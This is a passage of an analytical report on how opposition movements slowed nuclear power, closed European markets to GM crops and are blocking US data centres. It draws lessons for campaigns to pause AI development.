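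Interest made up an average of 46 percent of the upfront cost of an American reactor, according to a figure that Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues cite in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*. Lanouette reports that Diablo Canyon took 17 years and cost $5.6 billion.

As costs rose, utilities ordered fewer plants. In Washington state, the estimated cost of several plants rose from $4.1 billion to more than $24 billion. The utility building them cancelled most of them and defaulted on $2 billion of bonds. A 1978 law also opened the electricity market to independent producers, so investors increasingly bore the risk of overruns that utilities had once passed on to customers.

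### How the industry stopped learning

With fewer orders, builders get less practice. For many technologies, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and this percentage is the learning rate. If Q is the total capacity built so far and C₁ is the cost of the first unit, then

cost = C₁ × Q⁻ᵇ

learning rate = 1 − 2⁻ᵇ

A larger b means that cost falls faster. If b is negative, cost rises with experience and so the learning rate is negative too.

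*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang 2017) estimated learning rates for seven countries that had built 58 percent of the world's power reactors. Lang plotted each reactor's construction cost against the total capacity started worldwide by then, and fitted separate curves before and after the point where costs stopped falling. That point came in the late 1960s in the United States and later elsewhere.

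| Country | Learning rate before the reversal | Learning rate after |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | −94% |
| Canada | 27% | −23% |
| France | 34% | −28% |
| West Germany | 28% | −82% |
| Japan | 35% | −56% |
| India | 7% | −54% |
| South Korea | no reactors yet | 33% |
| All seven | 24% | −23% |

Suppose a plant costs $2,000 per kilowatt and the world's capacity then doubles three times. At a learning rate of 24 percent, the cost falls to 2,000 × 0.76³, or about $880. At −23 percent, it rises to 2,000 × 1.23³, or about $3,720. A reversal of this size makes a plant more than four times as expensive as it would have been.

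Lang calculated that if the early trends had continued, nuclear power in 2015 could have cost about a tenth of what it did. In his most optimistic scenario, reactors would have replaced enough coal and gas to prevent up to 9.5 million deaths, mostly from air pollution. Both figures assume that a trend from the industry's first two decades would have continued for another four. On that trend, an American reactor in 2015 would have cost $349 per kilowatt to build, less than a typical gas-fired plant. Lang chose the points where the trends reversed by looking at the data, which tends to exaggerate the contrast between the two periods. He didn't investigate what caused the reversal.

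A shortage of orders can't explain the rise in costs alone. Under the formula, costs stay the same if nobody builds anything, yet they rose while capacity was still growing. AI Impacts' argument that restrictions slowed learning therefore explains why plants didn't get cheaper, but something else must have made them more expensive. A long gap in construction can also destroy skills. When Georgia Power began building two new reactors at its Vogtle plant decades later, a contractor unprepared for nuclear work contributed to the delays, and few American manufacturers still made parts to nuclear standards.

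### Whether costs had to rise

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) concluded in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. If it did, the movement could hardly be held responsible for rising costs. They collected costs for 349 reactors, the data behind Lang's estimates, and found much milder increases in many countries than in the United States. In South Korea costs fell by half. The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank where two of the three worked, notes in a summary published under the same title that South Korea began with large imported reactors and that a single utility designs, builds and runs its plants.

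The study measured "overnight cost", which is what a plant would cost if it could be built in one night, with no interest. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that interest and long construction times are among the main reasons reactors are expensive. They also thought the French figures left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs. The figures showing falling costs in South Korea came from the country's own nuclear utility, and nobody had audited them. Costs had also fallen early on in other countries, but Koomey and his colleagues argued that the small demonstration reactors of the 1950s are a poor guide to plants many times larger.

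Gilbert and colleagues compared how far different kinds of power projects exceeded their budgets. The average overrun was 117 percent for nuclear reactors, 71 percent for hydroelectric dams, 8 percent for wind farms and 1 percent for solar plants. Large projects built on site seem hard to keep on budget even without much opposition, while factories can make millions of solar panels and improve with practice.

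Costs rose almost everywhere after 1970, as the critics say, whether or not interest is included. But they rose much faster in some countries than in others, which the technology alone can't easily explain. In Lang's table, costs rose fastest in the United States and West Germany, where opponents had ample access to the courts, and more slowly in France, where they had little. This is consistent with the idea that the movement mattered, but India is a counterexample, because costs rose quickly there although opponents had little power to delay a plant. More recently, a study that Pielke describes put the cost of China's newest reactors at about $1,300 per kilowatt, down from roughly $5,180 for a plant begun in 1987, though outsiders can't easily check Chinese figures.

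### What made American plants expensive

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) estimated a learning rate of −115 percent across 107 American plants, meaning that costs more than doubled each time the country's nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a standard design didn't lower costs either. They rose for all four of the standard designs that utilities built most often, and for three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

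For one common design, the researchers divided the plant's cost into 61 categories and measured how much each contributed to the increase between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. The reactor had stayed the same, but more people were needed to plan, check and manage its construction. According to a government database that the researchers consulted, the causes were a mixture of new safety rules, designers' reactions to those rules, constant rework and low morale.

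To see how much of this came from safety regulation, the researchers separately modeled the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with construction. A similar share came from research and design changes, including a thicker steel shell for a new cooling system. The rest came from declining performance on site, for instance when crews lacked tools. The model covers direct costs that make up only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, so the 30 percent figure can't be applied to nuclear power as a whole, although the Institute for Progress uses it that way.

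Their figures on productivity suggest the accident at Three Mile Island did matter. Productivity fell throughout the American construction industry in those years, but five to six times faster at nuclear sites. The sharpest drop came between 1979 and 1980.

A 1980 study cited by the Institute for Progress found that regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised the cost of an entire plant by 176 percent. Changes after Three Mile Island added perhaps another 10 to 15 percent to the labour and materials for a new plant. Together, these estimates imply that regulation made a new plant about three times as expensive. They leave out some of the disruption to plants already under construction, but a threefold increase is still well below the tenfold increase that AI Impacts attributes to safety oversight.

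### How much was the movement's doing

The American nuclear industry faced many economic problems at once, most of them unrelated to protest. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, first cites slowing demand. Electricity consumption had grown by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, fast enough to double in ten years, and utilities ordered reactors on the assumption that this would continue. After the oil shocks, growth fell to about 3 percent a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than 23 years.

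Utilities soon had far more capacity than they needed. They usually aim for 15 to 20 percent above peak demand, but the excess rose to 35 percent in 1975 and stayed at 30 percent or more until at least 1984. Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980. Builders had also started some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished, which made later changes almost certain. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

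Falling demand could delay a plant as much as a lawsuit could. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, suspended its Watts Bar 2 reactor in 1985 because it expected to need less power. The reactor opened in 2016, 43 years after construction began, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

Hultman and Koomey (2013) note that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island. This is good evidence against blaming the accident for everything, but the anti-nuclear movement could still have contributed to many of those early cancellations. Activists had been fighting reactors since Bodega Bay, the Calvert Cliffs ruling came in 1971, and the number of regulatory guides rose nearly sevenfold before the accident.

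Others do blame the accident. *How we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* argues that it halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics. Pielke cites Lovering's finding that reactors under construction during the accident and completed afterwards had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. General inflation in construction explains only part of the increase. In *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates; Disruption and Global Benefits Forgone*, the journal version of his paper, Lang estimates that the cost of American reactors rose about sevenfold for those begun between 1968 and 1978, while the cost of coal plants less than doubled between 1968 and 2006.

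The cost increase may be impossible to divide among its causes, because each one multiplied the effects of the others. Suppose the utility in the earlier example had borrowed at 5 percent instead of 10. Without a delay, its plant would have cost $5.5 billion. A three-year delay alone would add $0.9 billion, and a rise in interest to 10 percent alone would add $0.6 billion. Both together would add $2.6 billion. The extra $1.1 billion arises only when the delay and the higher interest rate occur together, so it could accurately be attributed to either one.

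How much of the regulation the movement caused is just as uncertain. Regulators had strong technical reasons to write new rules, since reactors had quickly become much larger and a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had disabled important safety equipment. They would have written some of those rules without any protests. But opponents demanded others, publicised the problems and used the hearings to make sure regulators couldn't ignore them.

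The movement probably wasn't the main reason American utilities stopped ordering reactors. They already had too much capacity and would have ordered far fewer anyway. But the movement made plants slower and riskier to finish just when utilities could least afford it, and at Shoreham it closed a plant after the owner had spent the money.

The case for the movement's influence is stronger in Italy and Germany. Closing a finished plant doesn't recover its construction cost, so high building costs are no reason to shut it. German reactors were valuable enough that the government agreed in 2021 to pay their owners about €2.4 billion in compensation. But some early closures have economic rather than political causes. Merrifield (2020), a former American nuclear regulator, told Congress that many American plants had closed because of cheap natural gas, subsidised renewable energy or both.

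### The return of nuclear power

Several governments have since removed restrictions on nuclear power. Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 phase-out law in May 2025. Italy's government approved a bill that year to allow reactors again, although voters had rejected an earlier revival in 2011. Illinois, which had banned new plants in 1987, allowed small reactors in 2023 and large ones in January 2026. A 2024 federal law capped some of the fees that reactor developers pay to the US regulator. In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered the regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050.

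The nuclear industry has gained customers in data-centre companies, which want large amounts of power at all hours and can pay for it years ahead. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Google made a similar agreement in 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. In January 2026 Meta announced deals with three companies for up to 6.6 gigawatts from existing plants and planned reactors. (A large reactor produces about one gigawatt.) Michigan's Palisades plant, which closed in 2022, received permission in August 2025 to operate again.

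Restarting old reactors avoids most of the problems that made nuclear power expensive, but few closed plants are in good enough condition. Three Mile Island, Duane Arnold and Palisades would together add about 2.3 gigawatts to the roughly 97 gigawatts of the American fleet. Adding much more would require new reactors, and the recent record is discouraging. The two new Vogtle reactors, which opened in 2023 and 2024, cost more than $30 billion, about twice the first estimate. More than 60 reactors are under construction worldwide, according to Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future*, but most are in countries such as China that never stopped building.

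Some restrictions on nuclear power have held. Germany's operators are demolishing their reactors, and in October 2025 one of them blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen, in Bavaria. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum that August, most of those who voted supported restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

These constraints lasted for decades, often longer than the large protests did. Belgium's law stood for 22 years. In the United States, no builder started a reactor for about 30 years after Three Mile Island, although no law forbade it. A parliament can repeal a ban quickly, but the constraint may last longer because builders need time to replace welders, suppliers and managers who have retired or moved to other industries.

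The constraint also lasted because electricity buyers lost fairly little by giving up nuclear power. Gas and coal plants supplied the same electricity, often at a lower price, and the harm from their pollution fell mostly on other people. Support for reactors recovered when demand for power rose and gas became less attractive because of climate or security concerns. A restriction on advanced AI would face pressure to loosen sooner if customers had no good substitute for the AI.

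## How retailers and regulators close a market: genetically modified crops

Unlike opponents of nuclear power, who received the same electricity as everyone else, opponents of genetically modified (GM) food could refuse to buy it. Between 1996 and 1999, European campaigners used this freedom to get GM ingredients out of most supermarket food, and governments stopped approving new GM crops.

GM crops carry genes that scientists have inserted or altered in a laboratory. The first to spread widely were soybeans that survive a common weedkiller and maize that makes its own insecticide. Farmers saved work or money by growing them. Shoppers got slightly cheaper food at best, so they had little reason to defend the technology.

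### From indifference to alarm

Scientists spliced foreign genes into bacteria in 1973 and into a plant by 1982, but in the mid-1980s most Europeans didn't know what the technology was. Europe had almost no rules on it until 1990.

Opponents used these quiet years to organise. *Fighting for the Future of Food*, FoodAnthro's review of a history of the conflict, traces the activists to earlier anti-war, anti-corporate and environmental movements. The German Greens entered the national parliament in 1983 and spent much of the decade fighting drug companies over genetic engineering. German activists turned to food in the early 1990s.

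Shoppers still didn't seem hostile to GM food in early 1996. That February, two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. The cans had a clear label, cost less than ordinary purée and sold well.

After insisting for years that beef was safe, the British government announced a month later that BSE, or "mad cow disease", had probably spread to people who ate infected beef. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but the officials who had vouched for beef were now vouching for GM food. The first American GM soybeans arrived in Europe the same year. Exporters had mixed them with ordinary beans, and manufacturers used soya in many processed foods, so shoppers couldn't avoid them as easily as they could avoid a can of purée. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, prompting headlines about tampering with nature.

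Newspapers wrote more about GM food and became more critical of it. Between 1996 and 1999, public opposition rose from 33 to 51 percent in Britain, from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece.

Mohorčich (2018) argues in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* that the opposition largely surprised GM companies because they thought of their work as humanitarian and good for the environment. Many people saw the companies as secretive and aggressive. In 1998 Monsanto, the American company behind the soybeans, spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign, but opposition kept growing.

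Campaigners achieved this without huge crowds. Some occupied Monsanto's offices in superhero costumes, and others took off their clothes at the World Food Summit. Mass-membership organisations such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth provided the money and staff.

### Why campaigners went after supermarkets

Monsanto sold seed to farmers, most of them in the Americas, so European shoppers could hardly boycott it, but they could boycott a supermarket. Levidow and Bijman (2002) explain in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry* that supermarkets had become more vulnerable because they sold so much food under their own names. A shop can stop stocking a manufacturer's biscuits if they cause a scandal, but a scandal over its own biscuits damages everything it sells.

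In March 1998 the British frozen-food chain Iceland became the first to abandon GM ingredients. Other large European chains followed in the spring of 1999, and by the end of that year every British chain had promised to keep GM ingredients out of its own-brand products.

Very few shoppers had to care for this to make sense. A chain should replace GM ingredients if it would otherwise lose more than a certain share of its sales:

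break-even share = cost of replacement / (sales × profit per pound of sales)

Suppose a chain sells £10 billion of food a year, loses 20 pence of profit with each pound of lost sales, and would pay £10 million a year for other ingredients. The break-even share is 10 / (10,000 × 0.2), or 0.5 percent. If one shopper in 200 would take their custom elsewhere, the chain should switch, even if the other 199 don't mind GM food. Hardly anyone would leave because the soya was no longer GM. (These figures are invented.)

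Each withdrawal also made the next one more likely. Worried shoppers could go elsewhere once a rival had switched, and growing demand made non-GM soya easier to buy. Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Carrefour, Migros and several other chains formed a consortium to obtain it. If shared buying halved the cost in the example, one shopper in 400 would be enough. This resembles Granovetter's threshold model, with a few dozen companies in place of a crowd.

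Supermarkets had first tried labelling. In mid-1999 the two largest Dutch chains asked their own-brand suppliers to label any GM ingredients, but most suppliers changed their recipes to avoid them. According to Levidow and Bijman, the chains also wanted common standards so that they wouldn't have to compete over whose food was more thoroughly non-GM. Most supermarkets charged nothing extra for non-GM food.

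Growers then lost their buyers. German supermarkets told French farmers that they wouldn't buy GM maize. The Dutch dairy industry was worried about customers abroad and in effect ruled out weedkiller-tolerant maize as cattle feed. Three of the largest chains in Spain belonged wholly or partly to French companies, which applied their non-GM policies there too.

The retailers may have overestimated the danger. In the mid-2000s, Europeans bought labelled GM foods in countries where shops still sold them. But supermarkets had little to gain by risking customers' objections when ordinary soya was available.

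The withdrawal also left a large gap in animal feed. Most soya and maize goes to animals, and keeping GM and non-GM crops separate was much harder in such quantities. Some chains promised meat from animals raised on non-GM feed, but several big British chains dropped this promise for poultry in 2013.

### Which industries are vulnerable

Sociologists who study why movements succeed have usually looked at the state, for instance at whether a movement has allies in parliament. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"*, argues that the structure of the target industry also matters, including its economics, organisation and culture. She considers industry structure a primary reason the campaign against genetically modified crops succeeded in western Europe.

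In *Targeting capital*, Schurman and Munro (2009) compared Britain, where the movement against genetically modified crops effectively closed the market, with the United States, where a similar movement had almost no effect. They treated food as a chain of companies from seed breeder to shop. Where a few buyers dominate the chain, a movement that persuades them can affect everyone who supplies them.

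*Reading Summaries (9)* (2017), a blogger's notes on their article, reports that the four largest food retailers had over 70 percent of sales in Britain but only 27 percent in the United States. American supermarkets were more inclined to side with food manufacturers and biotechnology companies, and American shoppers cared more about price and convenience and trusted regulators more.

Nobody can say how much the concentration of retailers mattered by itself, because the two countries differed in so many other ways. BSE, for example, was a European scandal. Two American cases offer some further evidence. McDonald's and a few large processors buy a great many American potatoes, and when they turned away from Monsanto's insect-resistant variety around 2000, Monsanto stopped selling it. The company also gave up on weedkiller-tolerant wheat in 2004, after foreign buyers made clear that they might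 refuse American wheat. In both cases, a few buyers were enough to make Monsanto give up the crop, even though American shoppers had not become more hostile.

### How governments stopped approvals

Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize in 1997, soon after the European Union approved it and before the supermarket chain Iceland changed its recipes. Supermarkets therefore can't have started the political resistance. More likely they strengthened it, because ministers could point out that even the companies selling food no longer wanted GM ingredients.

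*Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (Mitchell, 2003) reports that the EU last approved a GM crop for planting in October 1998. In June 1999, ministers from five countries, including France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The EU approved no more GM products until May 2004, when it allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn, although no law had imposed a moratorium.

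Because each country could set its own restrictions, campaigners could push for them in many places. Green parties also sat in several national governments. Once the rules differed between countries, companies had a reason to support common European rules, even strict ones.

*Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* described the campaigners' success in deflecting the European Commission as rare in EU policymaking, and predicted that changes in world agricultural markets would make it harder to repeat.

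### The effect on research

Plant scientists in Europe quickly cut back their field trials, from a peak of 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports on a survey for the European Commission that attributed the decline mainly to the unclear legal situation, which about 22 percent of respondents gave as their main reason for cancelling projects.

Activists raised the cost of trials by destroying crops, often at night and without seeking publicity. In Britain, 33 of 50 such actions were covert. Protecting one trial of GM wheat added £180,000 to its cost.

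The damage may have spread well beyond Europe. Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett traced 558 innovations meant to improve qualities of the product itself, such as nutritional content or ripening. UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations* reports that their flow levelled off around 1998 and then declined, although the researchers would have expected it to grow. Zilberman linked the drop most closely to the halt in European approvals and its influence on regulators elsewhere.

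The Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry body, paid for part of the study. The timing alone also doesn't prove the link, and Levidow and Bijman describe commercial problems that would have held back such products anyway. For example, a slow-ripening tomato took less energy to turn into paste but reduced the factory's output. Seed companies concentrated on big field crops, while food companies often wanted improvements in smaller crops such as coffee and cocoa.

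Even if the halt caused only part of the decline, it may have helped prolong the opposition. Bennett said scientists had hoped products with direct benefits would improve the public's view of the technology. Few such products were on sale, so people mostly knew GM food as something that helped farmers and Monsanto. Blocked experiments create a similar problem for geoengineering.

Schurman and Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food*, describe how some of the world's largest firms reduced their agricultural investment in the late 1990s, concentrated on a few crops or sold their agricultural divisions.

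### How protest entered German drug companies

The earlier German campaign shows how a movement can affect research inside a company it has failed to persuade. In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) studied six drug companies between 1980 and 1990. They read company documents and newspapers, watched television debates and interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists.

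Hoechst's $37 million plant in Frankfurt stood idle, and both Hoechst and Bayer moved work abroad, even though activists had no seats on the companies' boards and organised no effective boycott. The executives rejected the activists' arguments, and the law that parliament passed in 1990 allowed most of what the activists opposed.

Scientists and executives also came under personal pressure. Some scientists did not tell their children what they worked on, because teachers would criticise them. Others who had worked in a laboratory in the United States refused to do the same work when they returned to Germany. Executives who championed biotechnology risked their standing with colleagues, who already faced enough opposition from environmentalists over chemicals. Rivals on the board who wanted the money for their own divisions could cite public opposition, and so could chemists whose expertise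 biotechnology threatened to make obsolete.

The movement also made investments riskier. A Green environment minister in the state of Hesse blocked Hoechst's permits, which a later government restored. Approval took Hoechst four years or more, while Boehringer Mannheim got permission within months to expand a plant in conservative Bavaria. One executive told Weber and colleagues that, as a rule of thumb, going 50 percent over a drug's development budget reduces its total return by 10 percent, but launching it a year late reduces it by 30 percent.

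The same delay had different effects on different companies. Suppose a biotechnology project is expected to return 100 million marks and a chemical project 80 million. If a year's delay reduces the biotechnology project's return to 70 million, a company with a chemical division would build the chemical plant instead. A company that makes only drugs would compare the project with other biotechnology projects, which face the same delay, so its ranking of them wouldn't change.

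The results fit this explanation. Bayer, Hoechst, BASF and Merck, which all had large businesses outside drugs, had less success launching biotechnology products. Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim did well, as did Schering after it sold several chemical businesses. People with a medical, pharmaceutical or biochemical background held 65 percent of the seats on Boehringer Ingelheim's board, compared with 9 percent at Bayer.

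In 1988, Hoechst's board decided to put future biotechnology investments abroad, specifically to avoid approval delays and bad publicity. The movement probably affected that decision, even if Hoechst had other weaknesses. Diversified companies may be worse at biotechnology with or without protests, since BASF faced less local opposition than Schering and did worse. But Bayer and Hoechst had started early and held many patents, so they didn't lack knowledge.

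Moving abroad also caused problems. Bayer divided research, development and production among several American units that had little experience working together. After Germany relaxed its rules, Bayer's chief executive said it was "illusory" to hope that this work would return.

### What the campaign did not stop

Farmers in the Americas kept planting GM crops throughout the European moratorium. By 2001, GM varieties made up more than 90 percent of Argentina's soybeans and over 70 percent of American cotton. The world's GM area reached almost 60 million hectares in 2002, according to CORDIS's *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*, and has since grown to about 200 million. But nearly all of the early area was planted with just four crops (soybeans, maize, cotton and canola), and much of their harvest becomes fibre, oil or animal feed, including feed for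 European livestock. The movement was much more successful at keeping GM versions of other foods off the market.

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization in 2003. Three years later a panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that bans in six member countries lacked a proper risk assessment. It didn't decide whether GM food was safe. By then the EU had resumed approvals, and the ruling could not require supermarkets to stock GM food. A 2015 law let EU countries ban the planting of approved GM crops without claiming they were dangerous, and more than half of them did so. Farmers in the EU now grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

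The EU is now loosening its restrictions on plants made with "new genomic techniques", which can edit a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that such plants fall under the GM rules. In December 2025, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to exempt plants whose changes could also have arisen through conventional breeding. Seed bags would need a label, but food would not. Plants with more extensive changes, and any edited to tolerate weedkillers, would stay under the old rules. The exemption would not apply until two years after the law enters into force, by which time the original restrictions will have affected European plant breeding for about three decades.

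Without labels on food, campaigners will find it harder to repeat what they did in the 1990s. A supermarket can still ask suppliers about their seed, but shoppers won't see the difference on the packet.

### What the case suggests about pausing AI

In 2023, Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has also taken part in AI protests, studied the GM campaign to see whether protests could bring about a US-led pause in AI. Harrison concluded that this was possible but would be difficult in the short term, mainly because no party in power supported a pause.

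The GM case is encouraging for AI campaigners in some ways. A new and profitable technology with powerful owners lost most of a continent's food market within about three years. The protests were small, so low turnout at AI protests does not necessarily mean they will fail. But Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had far more members and money than PauseAI has.

Harrison also argued that the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s was probably stronger than the AI lobby of 2023. American biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. The comparison is less convincing now. Monsanto's market value was about $25 billion, less than a third of what Anthropic raised in its stock market listing.

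BSE and the cloning of Dolly the sheep were enough to turn Europeans against GM food, without any visible accident involving GM crops. Major scientific academies have since found the approved GM foods as safe as ordinary ones. Harrison infers that an AI trigger event need not be a disaster, and could be a strike by safety researchers or a wave of redundancies. That seems right, but people must also be able to act on the event. Shoppers who read about BSE could change what they bought that week, while people who read about the Hugging Face break-in had no comparable way to respond.

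Customers could stop using AI, but they may lose hours of work, whereas shoppers who avoided GM soya could buy a nearly identical product for the same price. Harrison replies that a pause on training new models would leave existing ones in use. This answers part of the objection, though customers would still have to go without the improvements they expect. In Germany, genetically engineered medicines made abroad sold without a boycott while activists were fighting production plants there. People seem to have tolerated the technology when they had a personal reason to want it.

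Harrison was sceptical that campaigns against AI companies could stop AI development, because people use AI for so many things and often for free. Competition among buyers also makes a boycott harder. A supermarket that kept GM soya feared losing customers to its rivals, but a bank or software company that rejects AI is more likely to fear falling behind its competitors. In illustration or children's books, the incentives may be closer to those supermarkets faced in the 1990s, because some customers dislike AI and a publisher can do without it. A boycott there could protect illustrators but would barely affect the training of new models.

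National governments also gave GM campaigners an advantage that AI campaigners mostly lack. Harrison notes that the EU's AI law limits member countries' power to impose stricter rules on the most capable models, and that a company facing tough rules in California could move to Texas. Harrison also cites research which found that citizen groups and companies each succeeded in about 60 percent of their lobbying efforts in Europe, while in the United States companies succeeded 89 percent of the time and citizen groups 40 percent.

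The pressure on German scientists may be easier to reproduce with AI, since AI companies also compete for researchers who care what their friends and families think. But the German companies that retreated had other businesses to invest in. By that logic, protest should have more effect on Google or Microsoft than on OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell little besides AI.

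## How local opposition blocks construction: data centres in the United States

Few customers are likely to boycott AI, but residents can refuse to let an AI company build near them, and large numbers of Americans began to do so in 2025 and 2026. According to the Rockefeller Institute, more than 350 people came to one town board meeting about a data centre planned in Lysander, in upstate New York. By comparison, London's march against AI in February 2026 had about 300 people at its peak.

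### The permits a data centre needs

Some AI data centres use more electricity than a small city (Fortune, 2026). A developer needs suitably zoned land, an approved site plan, a grid connection and usually water for cooling. It may also need state permits for air pollution from gas generators and stormwater runoff from the building site. Towns, counties, utilities and state agencies each control some of these approvals.

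A project that needs many approvals is easy to stop. If it needs five and has an independent 90 percent chance of getting each one, it has a 59 percent chance of getting all five. Opponents can also focus on the approving body most sympathetic to them, as critics of nuclear power did.

Towns seldom try to ban data centres permanently. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) explains that a permanent ban would almost certainly fail in court, because it excludes a lawful use of land. Most places instead adopt a moratorium while they write rules on matters such as noise and water. Some of these moratoria cover water and sewer connections, and a few cover electricity. Despite the legal risk, Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban in September (Urbano, *Data Centers*, 2026).

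Temporary bans can fail too. When Hill County became the first county in Texas to adopt one, a developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally have no zoning power. The county withdrew the moratorium after two weeks, and the developer dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. In California, a developer is challenging Imperial County's emergency moratorium, arguing that residents' opposition is not the immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare that the law requires.

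A pause usually costs a data-centre developer much less than a delay cost the owner of a half-built nuclear plant, because the developer has spent far less by then. A company suing Chatham County, North Carolina, over its moratorium says it had spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data centre. At 10 percent interest, a year's delay would add about $1.1 million, while the reactor in the earlier example lost about $50 million a month. The company would also lose a year of sales, which could matter far more when its competitors are building quickly, but it can abandon the site cheaply and apply somewhere else.

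### What opponents object to

Residents mostly complain that a data centre would raise their electricity bills, dry up wells and make constant noise. Many also resent the tax breaks that states offer developers. The worry about bills has some basis. Cornell University researchers studied four large power grids between 2020 and 2025 and found that data centres had raised wholesale prices, most of all where the grid was already stretched. Lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*.

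Secrecy has added to the anger. Greg LeRoy of Good Jobs First, a group that researches corporate accountability, told Mother Jones (2026) that developers use code names and insist on non-disclosure agreements, which makes people ask what the developers are hiding.

A factory that used as much water and power as a data centre would provoke most of the same complaints. In an interview covered in TechRadar's *‘I hate the way they are taking advantage of Texas’*, Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas after promising to pause data centres, objected to the terms on which companies build them. She says she doesn't hate the data centres themselves. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) lists some of the terms she wants, including licensed union labour and an end to non-disclosure agreements.

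Other opponents object to AI itself. Rachel May, a New York state senator, told a meeting in Syracuse that data centres serve a technology that "we cannot control" and that will probably put millions out of work, according to WRVO's *Speakers discuss AI data centers, battery-storage systems at Syracuse event* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders made the same connection in a bill he introduced on 25 March 2026. It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House of Representatives on 24 June. Herzog and Parson would probably class this as a moratorium used for bargaining, because it would end once Congress regulated AI. Donald Trump, who wants data centres built quickly, could veto the bill.

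In a CBS News exit poll in November 2026, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. The poll doesn't show whether people dislike data centres because of AI or came to dislike AI after a developer arrived. Some political groups want to combine opposition to AI with opposition to data centres. Heatmap reported that Guardrails Alliance, a fund that supports Democrats, sent every Democratic office in Congress a memo after the election on how to "channel anxieties about AI and data centers".

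The campaign against data centres seems to be mainly about land, water and utility bills, and to have support from many people who also distrust AI. Developers could win over some opponents by paying for their own power and reusing their cooling water. The remaining opponents would be fewer but harder to satisfy. For now, a refused permit delays a data centre whatever the reason for the refusal.

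### How fast the opposition has grown

Most national figures come from private trackers that count different things. The best known is Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. It sells its quarterly report, and developers worried about local opposition are likely customers. This gives it a reason to make the opposition look important, although its figures may still be right.

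Data Center Watch's first report found that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and it counted 142 activist groups in 24 states. It put the figure for the second quarter of 2025 alone at $98 billion. It released its report on the second quarter of 2026 in September 2026, and press headlines listed in Data Center Watch (2026), *Briefing 09/24/2026*, gave a figure of $68 billion.

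One campus can cost more than $20 billion, so a few projects can determine the total, and the lower figure doesn't mean that opposition weakened. The total also includes delayed projects, even if developers eventually build them.

State legislators introduced more than 190 bills on data centres in the first 11 months of 2025, about nine times as many as in 2024, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. Some of these bills encouraged data centres, and more than two dozen of the total became law. By 2 June 2026, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to ban data-centre development, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*.

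Local moratoria were still uncommon enough at the end of 2025 that the Mondaq briefing, written in February, called them an emerging tool and gave a few counties as examples. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a Heatmap count from that summer of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centres, including both moratoria and permanent rules. Eight more places adopted moratoria in one week of September, according to Urbano.

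Some of this growth is self-reinforcing. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in a neighbouring town across the state border. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted one after developers approached its neighbours, although nobody had proposed a data centre in Harpersville itself.

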